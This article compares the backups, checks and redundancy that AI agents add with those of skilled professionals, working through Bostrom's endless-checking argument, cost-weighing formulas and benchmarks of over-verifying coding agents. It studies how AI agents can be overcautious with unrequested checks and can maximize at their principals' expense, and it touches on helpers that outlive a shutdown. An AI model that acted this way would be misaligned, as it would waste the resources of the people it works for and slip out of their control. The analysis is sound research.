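# Comparing the backups, checks and redundancy that AI agents add with those of skilled professionals

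## Why compare an agent's safeguards with a professional's

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step work on a computer. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to do next, often for hours without a person watching. Suppose a company gives an agent the routine job of moving the customer database to a new server and then deleting the old copy. The company could also give this job to an engineer, and either would probably do a few things that the instruction doesn't mention.

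Before deleting anything, the engineer exports the whole database to a file and stores it separately. This is a backup, a saved copy or restore point that lets someone undo the work or recover from it. The engineer then counts the rows in every table on both servers and compares the totals. This is a check, a step that looks for errors in work already done or about to be done. The engineer may also set up a further server that receives every change made on the new one and takes over if the new one fails. This is redundancy, a second resource or method that runs in parallel so that one failure does not make the whole task fail. It cannot replace the backup, because the further server would also copy a mistaken deletion. All three are safeguards. A safeguard is any step that makes failure less likely or less harmful without itself advancing the task, which here is moving the customer data to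 the new server.

There is always another safeguard to add. The engineer could store another backup in another city, test it by restoring it on a spare machine, compare the tables row by row instead of just counting rows, and then repeat the comparison with different software in case the first program has a bug. Each step slightly reduces the residual risk, which is the probability of failure that remains with the existing safeguards. At some point the engineer stops and deletes the old copy. The question is whether an agent would also stop, and why.

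### Maximizers and satisficers

Two simple models of an agent give opposite answers. A success maximizer keeps raising the probability of task success whatever it costs. A satisficer stops once the outcome, or the residual risk, is good enough by a fixed standard. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea of satisficing to describe people, who tend to take the first answer that will do and move on to the next problem. In the database job, a satisficer with a standard of 1% makes its backup, compares the counts, estimates that the remaining risk is below 1%, and deletes the old copy. A maximizer with the same estimate looks for something else to verify. (A good engineer probably fits neither model exactly, and weighs the price of each safeguard against the loss it should prevent.)

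Giving an agent a modest goal does not make it a satisficer. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* describes an AI whose score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. One pink car earns the maximum score, but if the agent ranks its plans by expected score, it will still prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. The difference is only 0.0009 of a point, but a maximizer with no other goals will work for it.

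### Bostrom's argument about endless checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. One of its examples is an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns everything within reach into paperclips. The obvious remedy is to ask for a fixed number. Bostrom's answer is that an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips might be no safer. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

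1. The agent's only goal is that exactly one million paperclips exist.
2. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Since the score depends only on success, this is the action that makes success most probable.
3. The agent never gives a probability of exactly zero to having failed. It may have miscounted, its sensors may be faulty, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false.
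4. Some further action could always lower that probability a little.
5. The further action costs the agent nothing that it cares about.
6. Therefore the agent always prefers further action to halting.

The further actions start with counting the paperclips, recounting them, and inspecting each one against the specification. The agent can then build more computers to think harder about obscure ways it might have failed. Making extra paperclips would defeat the goal, but the agent can keep seeking more certainty without limit. Bostrom wrote that the agent would "quite possibly" always rate continued action above halting.

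Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a similar example in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. A broom has the task of filling a cauldron. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and still has spare resources, it will use them to become more certain, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak. Soares's explanation, which matters for any real agent, is that the broom's scoring function includes a full cauldron but leaves out everything else its owner cares about, such as a dry floor.

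This argument concerns an idealised agent, and no experiment supports it. John Danaher, who summarised it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014, did not know what to make of it. He saw no settled standard for deciding whether possibilities that look outlandish become probable once a machine is advanced enough. Still, the argument appears to be valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must find fault with one of the steps.

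### Competing goals, costs and deadlines

Most replies challenge the assumption that an agent loses nothing by checking further. People eventually stop recounting, partly because they want other things too. An engineer who spent a month confirming one database move would get nothing else done that month. Some goals also directly rule out excessive safeguards. For example, someone who wants a small storage bill cannot fill a data centre with backups.

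Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares answer this reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person's wish for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but a person who also wishes to improve the world has a set of wishes that nothing satisfies. In the same way, they argue, a single goal that an AI is never certain of having achieved is enough to keep it from being satisfied, because whatever resources its other goals leave over will go to that one. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use energy to make extra sure that the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might repaint it. The argument assumes that the other goals leave something over, which seems fair for a machine with a galaxy's resources but much less so for an agent whose other goals can always use another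 hour or dollar.

Gallow makes a more general version of the point about downsides in *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper that uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's claims about what intelligent agents will pursue. Something can be helpful to an agent even though the agent has no reason to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet most people do not try to become one, because they value the time it would take more than the money. So the usefulness of another check does not show whether the agent should make it. Some people respond that a superintelligent machine would face only small downsides whatever it pursued. Gallow replies that a downside is just something an agent does not want, so this response already makes a claim about the agent's desires, and that claim needs its own support.

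However, if nobody can assume that checking has little downside for an agent, nobody can assume that it has a large one either. In the database job, the company pays for the storage and its customers wait while the site is down. If neither the bill nor the delay matters to the agent's goals, another backup has no downside for the agent, and Bostrom's assumption holds for it after all. Gallow's own results offer some support for this worry. Gallow finds that even when desires are picked at random, rational choice leans towards options that leave less to chance, and an extra safeguard is plausibly such an option.

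The remaining reply relies on time pressure. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk, so the agent has reason to avoid both. But this applies only before the delivery. Afterwards, an agent that still doubts whether it delivered the milk has unlimited time to check. Limiting the goal's scale to one quart therefore does not by itself prevent endless checking.

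A goal of achieving a fixed amount can limit an agent's checking if it also has a time limit. If the goal is to get one quart of milk within the next ten minutes, no check after that can change whether the milk arrived on time. A check is useful only while the agent can still fix the problems it finds. The same reasoning applies to a recurring goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. An agent could take over the planet to recount this year's output, but people might resist or the upheaval might wreck the factory, and either would threaten next year's output. After a few thousand recounts, those risks, however small, are surely larger than the chance of a remaining miscount.

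Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, shows how a deadline can end an agent's checking without limiting the effort it spends beforehand. In its example, a broomstick must have a cauldron at least 90% full before 1pm. The broomstick can easily reach the highest possible score, but it obeys Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never be completely certain of a matter of fact. Because it is never certain that the cauldron is full enough, another bucket always raises its expected score slightly, so it keeps pouring with as much effort as it can muster until 1pm. Arbital's definition of a task therefore requires a limit on effort as well as on space and time. Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* adds a practical difficulty. Tyler thinks it feasible to build a machine that switches itself off at a set time, but warns that any helpers it has built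 or hired may carry on without it.

Deadlines do much to limit checking in ordinary work. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, makes the related point that short time horizons and goals that need few resources reduce the value of long-term investment in infrastructure. An agent asked to move a company's database by Monday, for example, has no time to build a data centre, but it can still make many unnecessary copies over the weekend.

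One could instead change the agent's decision rule. Arbital suggests a broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, carries it out, and then stops. This is a true satisficer. Its rule gives it no reason to aim for 96%, but as *soft optimizer* points out, the rule also permits a plan with a 99.999999% chance. Bostrom similarly objected that if the first acceptable plan the agent thinks of is the maximizer's plan, the agent will adopt it. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post, goes further and argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to meet its standard. Several commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, though much of the disagreement was about what "satisficer" should mean. Whether or not the post is right, a satisficer can behave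 exactly as a maximizer would on a single occasion.

### Why the amount of checking settles nothing

If the log of the database move lists nine safeguards where an engineer would typically have used five, the agent might be a maximizer. It might also add more checks because they take it less time, if a comparison that takes an engineer an afternoon takes the agent forty seconds. It might have good reason to be less certain, because it has never seen the database before and the engineer has looked after it for years. Or it might be doing careful work. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) found that agents which checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next. A low count is also inconclusive, since a maximizer with permission to write to only one disk may end up with fewer safeguards than a strict satisficer with a large budget.

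Comparing agents with skilled people can help sort these explanations. Skilled people know what can go wrong with a database, but each safeguard takes them time or money, and they have to stop at some point. Where they stop shows how much protection they choose when they have to weigh it against that time and money. The human baseline is the measured distribution of what skilled people do on the same task under the same conditions. It has to be a distribution because competent engineers differ, and an agent that adds more safeguards than the average engineer may still fall well within their range.

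The agent and the professional should be compared under the same conditions, because people change how much they check when the effort or the stakes change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance, in which people accept an incorrect output from an AI. Participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient to them. An engineer with an hour and no storage budget is therefore a poor standard for an agent with a weekend and free storage. Professionals also sometimes check too little. The same work points out that a reviewer who skims a code change is weighing effort against benefit, since clicking "approve" takes far less effort than running the tests. An agent that checks more than such a reviewer may be making up for a human lapse.

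The professional baseline is a reference point, not an ideal. It is most useful when an experimenter changes the stakes or the price of a safeguard for both groups and compares how their behavior changes. If storage suddenly cost a hundred times as much, most engineers would probably give up the third backup, and an agent that kept making it at the company's expense would be harder to describe as merely careful. Researchers have studied parts of such a test. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), for example, measured how agents cut back costly verification of a reliable partner. No published study is known to have run the whole test.

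## What maximizing, satisficing and weighing costs each predict

Without a rule for when to stop adding safeguards, it is only a guess that an engineer would give up the third backup when storage becomes expensive. The obvious standard is a cost-weighing agent, which adds a safeguard only while the loss it expects to prevent exceeds the price. The price is the money, time or reward that the agent gives up to add one more safeguard, and the stakes are the loss if the task fails. With a few assumptions, this rule gives exact numbers, and we can then work out what a satisficer, a success maximizer and a creature of habit would do in the same cases. The numbers come from algebra, not from measurements of engineers or agents.

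### When another check stops paying

Suppose the database move contains a serious error with probability p, and each check misses a share m of such errors. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so that one check's missing an error makes the next no more likely to miss it. Two checks then miss m × m of the errors, and n checks miss mⁿ. The residual risk after n checks is p·mⁿ. If each check costs c and a failed move loses L, the total expected cost (the average over many such moves) is

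cn + Lp·mⁿ

Each check adds the same amount to the first term and cuts the second by the same proportion, so each check saves fewer dollars than the one before. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.2, one move in twenty contains an error and each check catches four errors in five. If a failure would cost $100,000, the expected loss before any checking is $5,000. The first check prevents $4,000 of it, the second $800, the third $160, the fourth $32 and the fifth $6.40. At $10 a check, a cost-weighing agent makes four checks.

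In general, the nth check prevents an expected loss of Lp·mⁿ⁻¹(1 − m), and it is worth adding as long as that amount exceeds c. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models AI agents that pass work along a chain and gives a broader version of this rule, in which a higher level of checking is justified only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. The model also includes fresh mistakes, which an agent makes in its own work after checking the material it received. Where these mistakes cause most failures, even a perfect check on the incoming material is worth little.

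Treating n as a continuous quantity gives a formula for the best number of checks. Total cost is lowest where a sliver more checking saves exactly what it costs, which happens when c = Lp·mⁿ·ln(1/m). Solving for n gives

n = ln(Lp·ln(1/m) / c) / ln(1/m)

For a $100,000 loss and $10 checks the answer is 4.16. An agent cannot make 0.16 of a check, so one compares the total cost at the whole numbers on either side, and four is cheaper than five. Doing this for three losses and three prices gives nine cells:

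| Loss if the task fails | Checks at $1 each | Checks at $10 each | Checks at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| $10 million | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Zero checks is correct when $1,000 is at stake and a check costs $100. An unchecked move has an expected loss of only $50, so the check cannot pay for itself, and an agent that skips it is not being careless. Nine checks is correct when $10 million is at stake and each check costs $1, but only by two cents, since the total expected cost is $9.28 with eight checks and $9.26 with nine. The cost curve is often this flat near the best number, so a difference of one check between an agent and an engineer means very little.

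In the model, the number of checks depends only on the ratio of the loss to the price of a check. The agent makes three checks when a $1 check guards against a $1,000 loss, and also three when a $100 check guards against a $100,000 loss. An experimenter can test the model by multiplying both amounts by a hundred, which should not change the number of checks.

A cost-weighing agent also has no fixed level of acceptable risk. When each check costs $10, it accepts a residual risk of 1% with $1,000 at stake, but less than one in a million with $10 million at stake. The expected loss it leaves in place stays roughly constant, at $10, $8 and $6.40 going down the middle column.

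### The stakes slope and the price slope

The stakes slope is the change in the number of safeguards when the stakes grow by a given factor, and the price slope is the same thing for the price. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the formula splits into a constant, plus ln L divided by ln(1/m), minus ln c divided by ln(1/m). With m = 0.2, ln(1/m) is 1.61, so the stakes slope is 1/1.61, or about 0.62 checks for each unit of the natural logarithm of the stakes, and the price slope is −0.62. Multiplying the stakes by ten therefore adds 1.43 checks, and multiplying them by a hundred adds 2.86, which appears in the table as steps of three because checks come in whole numbers.

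The initial error probability p does not affect either slope. An agent that thinks errors are five times as likely, 25% instead of 5%, makes exactly one more check in every cell. The continuous formula gives the same shift, except in the corner where the best number of checks is near zero. An agent that is new to the database, and so expects more errors, can therefore make more checks than the engineer throughout while responding to stakes and prices in exactly the same way.

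The quality of the checks changes the slopes. If each check misses half the errors instead of a fifth, the slope rises to 1.44, because an agent needs more weak checks than strong ones to reduce risk by the same amount. An agent and an engineer may therefore have different slopes only because they have different tools.

### What the other rules predict

A satisficer with a fixed standard for residual risk ignores both the amount at stake and the cost of a check. Two checks leave a risk of 0.002 and three leave 0.0004, so a satisficer with a standard of 0.001 makes three checks in all nine cells. An agent that weighs costs would make more checks when $10 million is at stake, and fewer when $1,000 is at stake and a check costs $100.

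A satisficer can also set its standard in dollars, for example by stopping once the expected loss is below $1. It then makes three, six and nine checks as the stakes rise, which matches the cost-weighing agent at $1 a check, but it makes the same number even when each check costs $100. Its stakes slope is normal and its price slope is zero, so changing the stakes alone would not distinguish it from the cost-weighing agent.

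A success maximizer uses every check allowed. Twenty checks leave a residual risk of about five in ten thousand trillion, and the twenty-first still lowers it. Its count is the same in every cell, and so is that of an agent with a fixed habit, such as one that always runs the five checks on a standard list. Flat slopes therefore fit at least three rules. What separates them is how the count responds to other changes, such as a higher limit on checks or checks of lower quality. Starting from the middle cell, with $100,000 at stake, $10 checks and a limit of 20, the rules predict:

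| Rule | Starting case | Loss × 100 | Price × 10 | Limit raised to 40 | Each check misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighing agent | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Satisficer, risk below 0.001 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Satisficer, expected loss below $1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Success maximizer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Fixed habit of five checks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only the success maximizer responds to the limit. If the limit were five, the maximizer would be indistinguishable from the agent with the habit, so an experiment needs to allow far more checks than any sensible person would make.

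A limit on money works less well, because a success maximizer then runs far fewer checks as the price rises, even though it is indifferent to cost. With $200 to spend, it can afford 20 checks at $10 each but only two at $100. It is still identifiable because it spends the whole budget, and spends the same amount whatever the stakes.

### Checks that fail together

All of these predictions assume that checks are independent, but real checks rarely are. If the move has garbled some customers' addresses, counting the rows will not reveal it, even if the count is repeated, because no rows are missing. Redundancy has the same weakness. A flood can disable both a server and its spare if they are in the same building.

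Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved how repeated checks affect errors in the ideal case. An agent generates answers until one passes all of a set number of checks. If each check passes a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, every additional check multiplies the odds that the accepted answer is wrong by a/(1 − r). With a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, that factor is 0.22. Repeating the check helps only if it passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and false rejections add work because the agent has to redo good answers.

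The proof also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If the checker accepts some wrong answers every time, the odds may not keep falling at that rate. The assumption did not hold when Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the checker, because it accepted naturally occurring mistakes at a different rate from mistakes the researchers had planted.

In a variant of the reference model, row counting can't detect a tenth of all errors, however often the agent repeats it, and each count misses one in nine of the rest. A single count still catches 80% of errors. But with $10 million at stake, the best number of checks at the three prices drops from 9, 7 and 6 to 6, 5 and 4, and the stakes slope drops from 0.62 to 0.46. The errors that counting can't detect leave an expected loss of $50,000, no matter how many counts the agent runs. A different kind of check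 that caught four fifths of the remaining errors, perhaps a comparison of the addresses themselves, would be worth up to $40,000.

The satisficer's standard is a residual risk of 0.001, but row counting alone can never bring the risk below 0.005. If the satisficer has no other check and does not realise that its counts share a blind spot, it keeps counting until it reaches the limit, as a success maximizer might. A success maximizer that understood the problem would switch to other kinds of check, because repeating the same one soon stops lowering the risk. Twenty different checks, each aimed at something the others would miss, therefore fit a success maximizer much better than twenty identical row counts, which are rather weak evidence of maximizing and look more like a habit or an agent stuck in a loop.

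Experiments suggest that AI checkers share many of their failures. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VStress*, measured how much information another check adds to those already made. The score was 0.0126 for asking the same model again, 0.0462 for asking a variant from the same model family and 0.0913 for asking a model from a different family, about seven times the first figure. In a controlled simulation, they also gradually made five checkers' errors more alike. A majority vote of the five was at first 0.11 more accurate than a single checker, but this advantage fell to zero once the checkers shared all their errors.

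Even models from different companies share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The usual correction for correlated votes divides the number of judges k by 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and the first five were already worth 1.96. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once.

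People often disagree on Kohli's items, so some of those "errors" may be defensible readings, and the figure for checking a database could be quite different. The same correction gave a similar result in mathematics, where right and wrong are clearer. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), an automatic grader's mistakes on eight answers to the same question carried only as much information as 1.7 independent cases. The mistakes clustered where the grader had to parse a structure such as a fraction or an interval, but hardly at all where it only had to tidy up formatting.

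People's checks also fail together. Engineers account for this in nuclear plants with a standard method called THERP, which raises the estimated chance of a second human error after a first. If a person would normally miss an error 20% of the time, THERP puts the chance of missing it after a previous miss at 24% under low dependence, 31% under moderate dependence and 60% under high dependence. In the reference model, two checks leave a residual risk of 0.006 under high dependence, instead of 0.002.

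These percentages are less exact than they look. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original values had no documented basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Their own estimates, from students starting up a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% dependence across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions, so the range is better evidence of the overall uncertainty than of the dependence in any particular pair. Kohli reports 5.79 effective votes for human annotators on the main dataset, compared with 2.18 for the models. If that difference carries over to professional work, a second human reviewer adds more protection than a second AI reviewer, and professionals would be better protected than AI agents by the same number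 of checks.

### How often to make a backup

The reference model suits checks on a finished piece of work. Backups during a long job follow a different rule because the amount of work they protect keeps growing. Suppose the database move takes several days and a crash sends the agent back to its last checkpoint, a backup of the job's state. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work the agent has to redo after a crash.

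In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), John W. Young, an engineer at Martin Marietta, set the best interval between checkpoints at √(2CM), where C is the time one checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains why. With an interval of T, saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so redoing lost work takes up a fraction T/(2M). As T grows, the first fraction falls and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. If a checkpoint takes one minute and the system fails every 5,000 minutes on average, the best interval is 100 minutes, and saving and redoing work each take up 1% of the time. If a checkpoint takes four minutes, the best interval doubles to 200. Researchers and practitioners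 have used Young's rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

Young's rule counts only time, but stakes are easy to add. If losing an hour of work is v times as bad, the best interval between backups shrinks by a factor of √v. A hundredfold rise in the stakes then calls for ten times as many backups, whereas in the table of checks it called for only three more checks. A cost-weighing agent might therefore go from 5 backups to 50 when the stakes rise a hundredfold, but it would not go from 5 checks to 50, at least if its checks were anywhere near as good as those in the model.

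Zhao and colleagues adapted the rule to AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The agent verifies its work every k steps and, if the check finds an error, returns to the last accepted checkpoint and redoes the whole segment. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the compute a check uses, measured in calls to the model. When both ε and cε are small, the best k is close to √(c/ε). Young's factor of √2 drops out because the agent must redo a whole segment after a failure instead of half of one. The result holds only if part of the compute for each check is fixed, regardless of how much work is checked. If the compute is proportional to the amount of work checked, waiting saves nothing and the agent should check after every step.

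In the test, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 4.9% per step. A program checked the segments perfectly, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The checking intervals that used the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had forecast from separate data. On 100 new chains, with each check counted as 0.874 calls, the rule picked an interval of 4 steps, which again used the fewest calls of the options that met the reliability target. One of these chains failed, compared with 49 in another set of 100 that had no checks.

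The best interval doubled from 4 to 8 to 16 steps partly because the experiment compared only a coarse grid of intervals. The exact formula gives about 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps. A more serious limitation here is that every interval was set by the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its memory and tools, and not by GPT-6 Astra. The experiment confirms that the rule finds the lowest-cost schedule for a real model's errors, but it doesn't test whether an agent choosing its own intervals would check less often as the cost of checking rose.

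### Where to spend the checks

Some parts of a job deserve more checking than others. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, with a fixed budget and checks that each use the same amount of it, the best policy is to check cases in order of how much a check is expected to reduce error, starting with the largest reduction. The model also includes shared failures. Its checker errs in 2% of ordinary cases and, in the harshest setting, in every case where a common cause misleads everyone.

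Adding more checks can quickly stop improving a coding agent's results. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the model MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 software-repair tasks. At each checked step, the agent proposed five possible actions and picked the best one. It solved 75.5% of the tasks with no checking. Checking every step raised this to 76.0% but cost 2.32 times as much. Checking only the closing phase of each task, 4% of the steps, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost of no checking.

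The success rates are too close to rank these options, because each checked setting was run only once and results without checking varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The costs differed much more, with no visible improvement from the extra spending. Checking every fifth step gave 75.0% at 1.39 times the cost, which suggests that the choice of steps matters more than their number. Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide which steps to check. It selected 3.43% of them, and the agent solved 77.2% of the tasks at 1.09 times the original cost, though this figure excludes the cost of running the small model.

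An agent that cared only about success and knew these figures would have no reason to check every step. Checking everything can come from poor judgment about where checks help, so a success maximizer with good judgment might run fewer checks than a careless agent that checks out of habit.

### Is the cost-weighing agent a maximizer too?

One could object that none of this tests for maximizing, because the agent that weighs costs is also a maximizer. It chooses the number of checks with the lowest total expected cost, which is the same as maximizing net value. On this view, it differs from the agent that never stops checking only in having a better objective.

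The success maximizer is a cost-weighing agent that gives cost zero weight, which limits what the comparison can find. Suppose an agent counts each dollar it spends on checks as only w dollars. The formula for the best number of checks is the same, with wc in place of c. At w = 1 the agent reproduces the nine-cell table. At w = 0.01 it makes three more checks in every cell, with the same slopes. As w approaches zero, the best number grows without bound, and at zero the agent uses every check allowed. The agent in Bostrom's argument also has w = 0, since it loses nothing it cares about by checking further.

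The test can detect only indifference to cost, so it cannot show whether an agent maximizes something. An agent that cared only about maximizing its company's profits would respond perfectly to stakes and prices and pass. An agent would also pass if it gave full weight to the prices in the experiment but ignored costs the experimenter had left out, such as the time colleagues spend reading its reports.

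Even partial indifference to cost is hard to establish. The agent with w = 0.01 treats a $100 check as if it cost $1. Most employers would want to know about that, but the agent's slopes are normal, and only its high check counts reveal the indifference. Pessimism about errors could not fully explain those counts, because even an agent certain that the move contained an error would make only about two extra checks. But an agent that believed failure would cost a hundred times the stated loss would produce the same nine counts.

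## Choosing tasks and recording safeguards in the same way for people and agents

In the reference model, an agent that counts every dollar in full and one that counts each dollar as a cent differ by only three checks. An experimenter therefore has to count safeguards accurately, and equally so for people and agents, although the two leave very different records of their work. The accuracy of these counts depends largely on the choice of task.

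### What a suitable task needs

A suitable task has a clear end point, a known chance of error, and failures that the experimenter can observe. Safeguards should be optional and unrequested, with room to add far more than any sensible person would. These criteria come from reasoning about the test, but existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) show how to meet most of them.

A task has a clear finish if a program can tell from the final state of the computer whether the job is complete. Writing a report has no clear finish, because a person who rereads a paragraph may be checking it or still writing it. The database move qualifies because it is complete once the new server holds the customer data, the company's software uses that server, and the old copy is gone.

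Safeguards are optional only if nothing in the task asks for them. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unnecessary precautions by coding agents, uses brief instructions written in the style of a project's maintainer, with no prohibitions or requests for assurance. It also removes files of instructions for coding assistants. The database instruction could be "Move the customer database to the new server and delete the old copy", without "carefully" or "make sure". For each task, an answer card lists the smallest set of actions that completes the job, including any ordinary testing it needs. An experimenter should write this card before seeing any results and count every protective step that isn't on it as a safeguard.

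Small changes in the wording of an instruction have large effects on how much agents check. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 48 small jobs, such as running a test and reporting the result. When the instruction stated how much to check, the models did more than that in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs. When it didn't, they exceeded a looser limit in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs.

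The experimenter can control the chance of error by supplying the copying tool and making it damage the data in 5% of runs. Some errors should remove rows and others should garble addresses, so that no single check catches everything. Both groups need the same information about the error rate. A plain figure in the tool's documentation is preferable to a warning, which would amount to asking for checks. The planted errors should also resemble natural ones, because a checker such as GPT-6 Astra can treat the two differently.

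The experimenter keeps an untouched copy of the database and compares it with the new server afterwards to detect failures. The task must also be hard enough for failures to occur. In Luo, Liu and colleagues' jobs, each leading model succeeded in at least 98.8% of its runs with excess checking and in all of its runs without it, so there was almost nothing for the extra checks to catch. They also deliberately excluded tasks where the right amount of checking depends on how serious a failure would be, which are the tasks that matter here.

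Finally, both the people and the agents need ample disk space, spare machines, several hours and permission to use them all. Any limit on the number of commands should be high.

### What to record about each safeguard

With such a task, the experimenter can go through the log and make one entry for each safeguard. The entry gives its type, whether anyone requested it, whether it came before or after completion, whether it was independent of earlier safeguards, what it cost and how much risk it removed. Suppose an engineer takes six steps that nobody requested:

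| Safeguard | Type | Before or after completion | Independent of earlier ones | Cost | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports the database to another disk | Backup | Before | Yes | 20 minutes | $4,500 |
| Counts the rows on both servers | Check | Before | Yes | 5 minutes | $400 |
| Counts them again | Check | Before | No | 1 minute | $44 |
| Counts them a third time | Check | Before | No | 1 minute | $5 |
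| Compares the customers' addresses | Check | Before | Yes | 30 minutes | $40 |
| Adds a standby for the new server | Redundancy | After | Yes | 60 minutes | $90 |

The dollar figures are invented but follow from stated assumptions. The move has a 5% chance of a serious error, which would cost $100,000 without a backup and $10,000 with one. Row counting misses the kind of error described earlier, and comparing addresses catches four fifths of the errors that remain. The new server has a 1% chance of failing in its first week, which would cost $10,000, and the standby prevents nine tenths of that loss. If the engineer's time costs a dollar a minute, all six steps, even the third count, are worth their cost.

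The last column is in dollars because a backup reduces the cost of an error without making it less likely. The value of a safeguard also depends on which safeguards came before it. The backup removes $4,500 of expected loss when the engineer makes it first, but would remove only $91 after the four checks, because few errors would be left. The experimenter should value the safeguards in the order the worker added them, since this gives the value each one had when the worker decided to add it.

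Separating safeguards from necessary steps requires written rules. Luo, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that replays an agent's commands and applies such rules. A command counts as a test run only if it printed results. A loop that runs a test five times counts as five runs. Repeating a test because the software environment was broken doesn't count as excess, and in editing jobs, the count starts only after the last edit. Similar rules would work for an engineer's command history.

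**Completion.** *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest moment at which an agent has produced a complete solution and examines the checks that follow. The database job would normally be complete when the old copy is deleted. Safeguards added after completion deserve particular attention because they resemble the endless recounting in Bostrom's argument, although a late check can still be useful while a backup exists. The completion point is sometimes hard to identify. When Luo, Liu and colleagues audited their program on a sample of editing jobs, it marked 28 runs as complete, but human annotators agreed on only 19 of them.

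**Independence.** Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses followed this rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An experimenter who only counted checks would still credit both. The experimenter should therefore record whether a later check used different data or a different method, and whether the person or agent already knew the earlier result. Running both checks on deliberately damaged databases would show how many errors they both miss.

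Each safeguard's entry should include the worker's time, computing and storage charges, and any delay to other people. Researchers should not assume that these are the same for an agent and an engineer.

**Risk removed** is the hardest entry to fill in, because when a check finds no error, there may have been none to find. Luo, Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They replayed each agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment up to the point where its solution was complete, then used the benchmark's own evaluator to see whether the solution was right. The agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones, and they repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. Multiplying these averages suggests that checking led the agents to repair about 30% of wrong solutions.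 In the reference model, a single check catches 80% of errors, so counting real checks on difficult work may greatly overstate the risk they remove.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also records why the agent stopped, which is worth recording here too. Its labels distinguish an agent that stopped after a successful check from one that stopped without checking and one that saw a failure and ignored or dismissed it.

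### Forty-eight people and sixty-four agent runs

The closest existing work to a common record for people and agents is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It collected 48 human and 64 agent recordings of the same 16 tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, administrative computation, writing and design. Three freelance professionals did each task with whatever tools they liked, and so did four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. All four are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the measurement problems remain.

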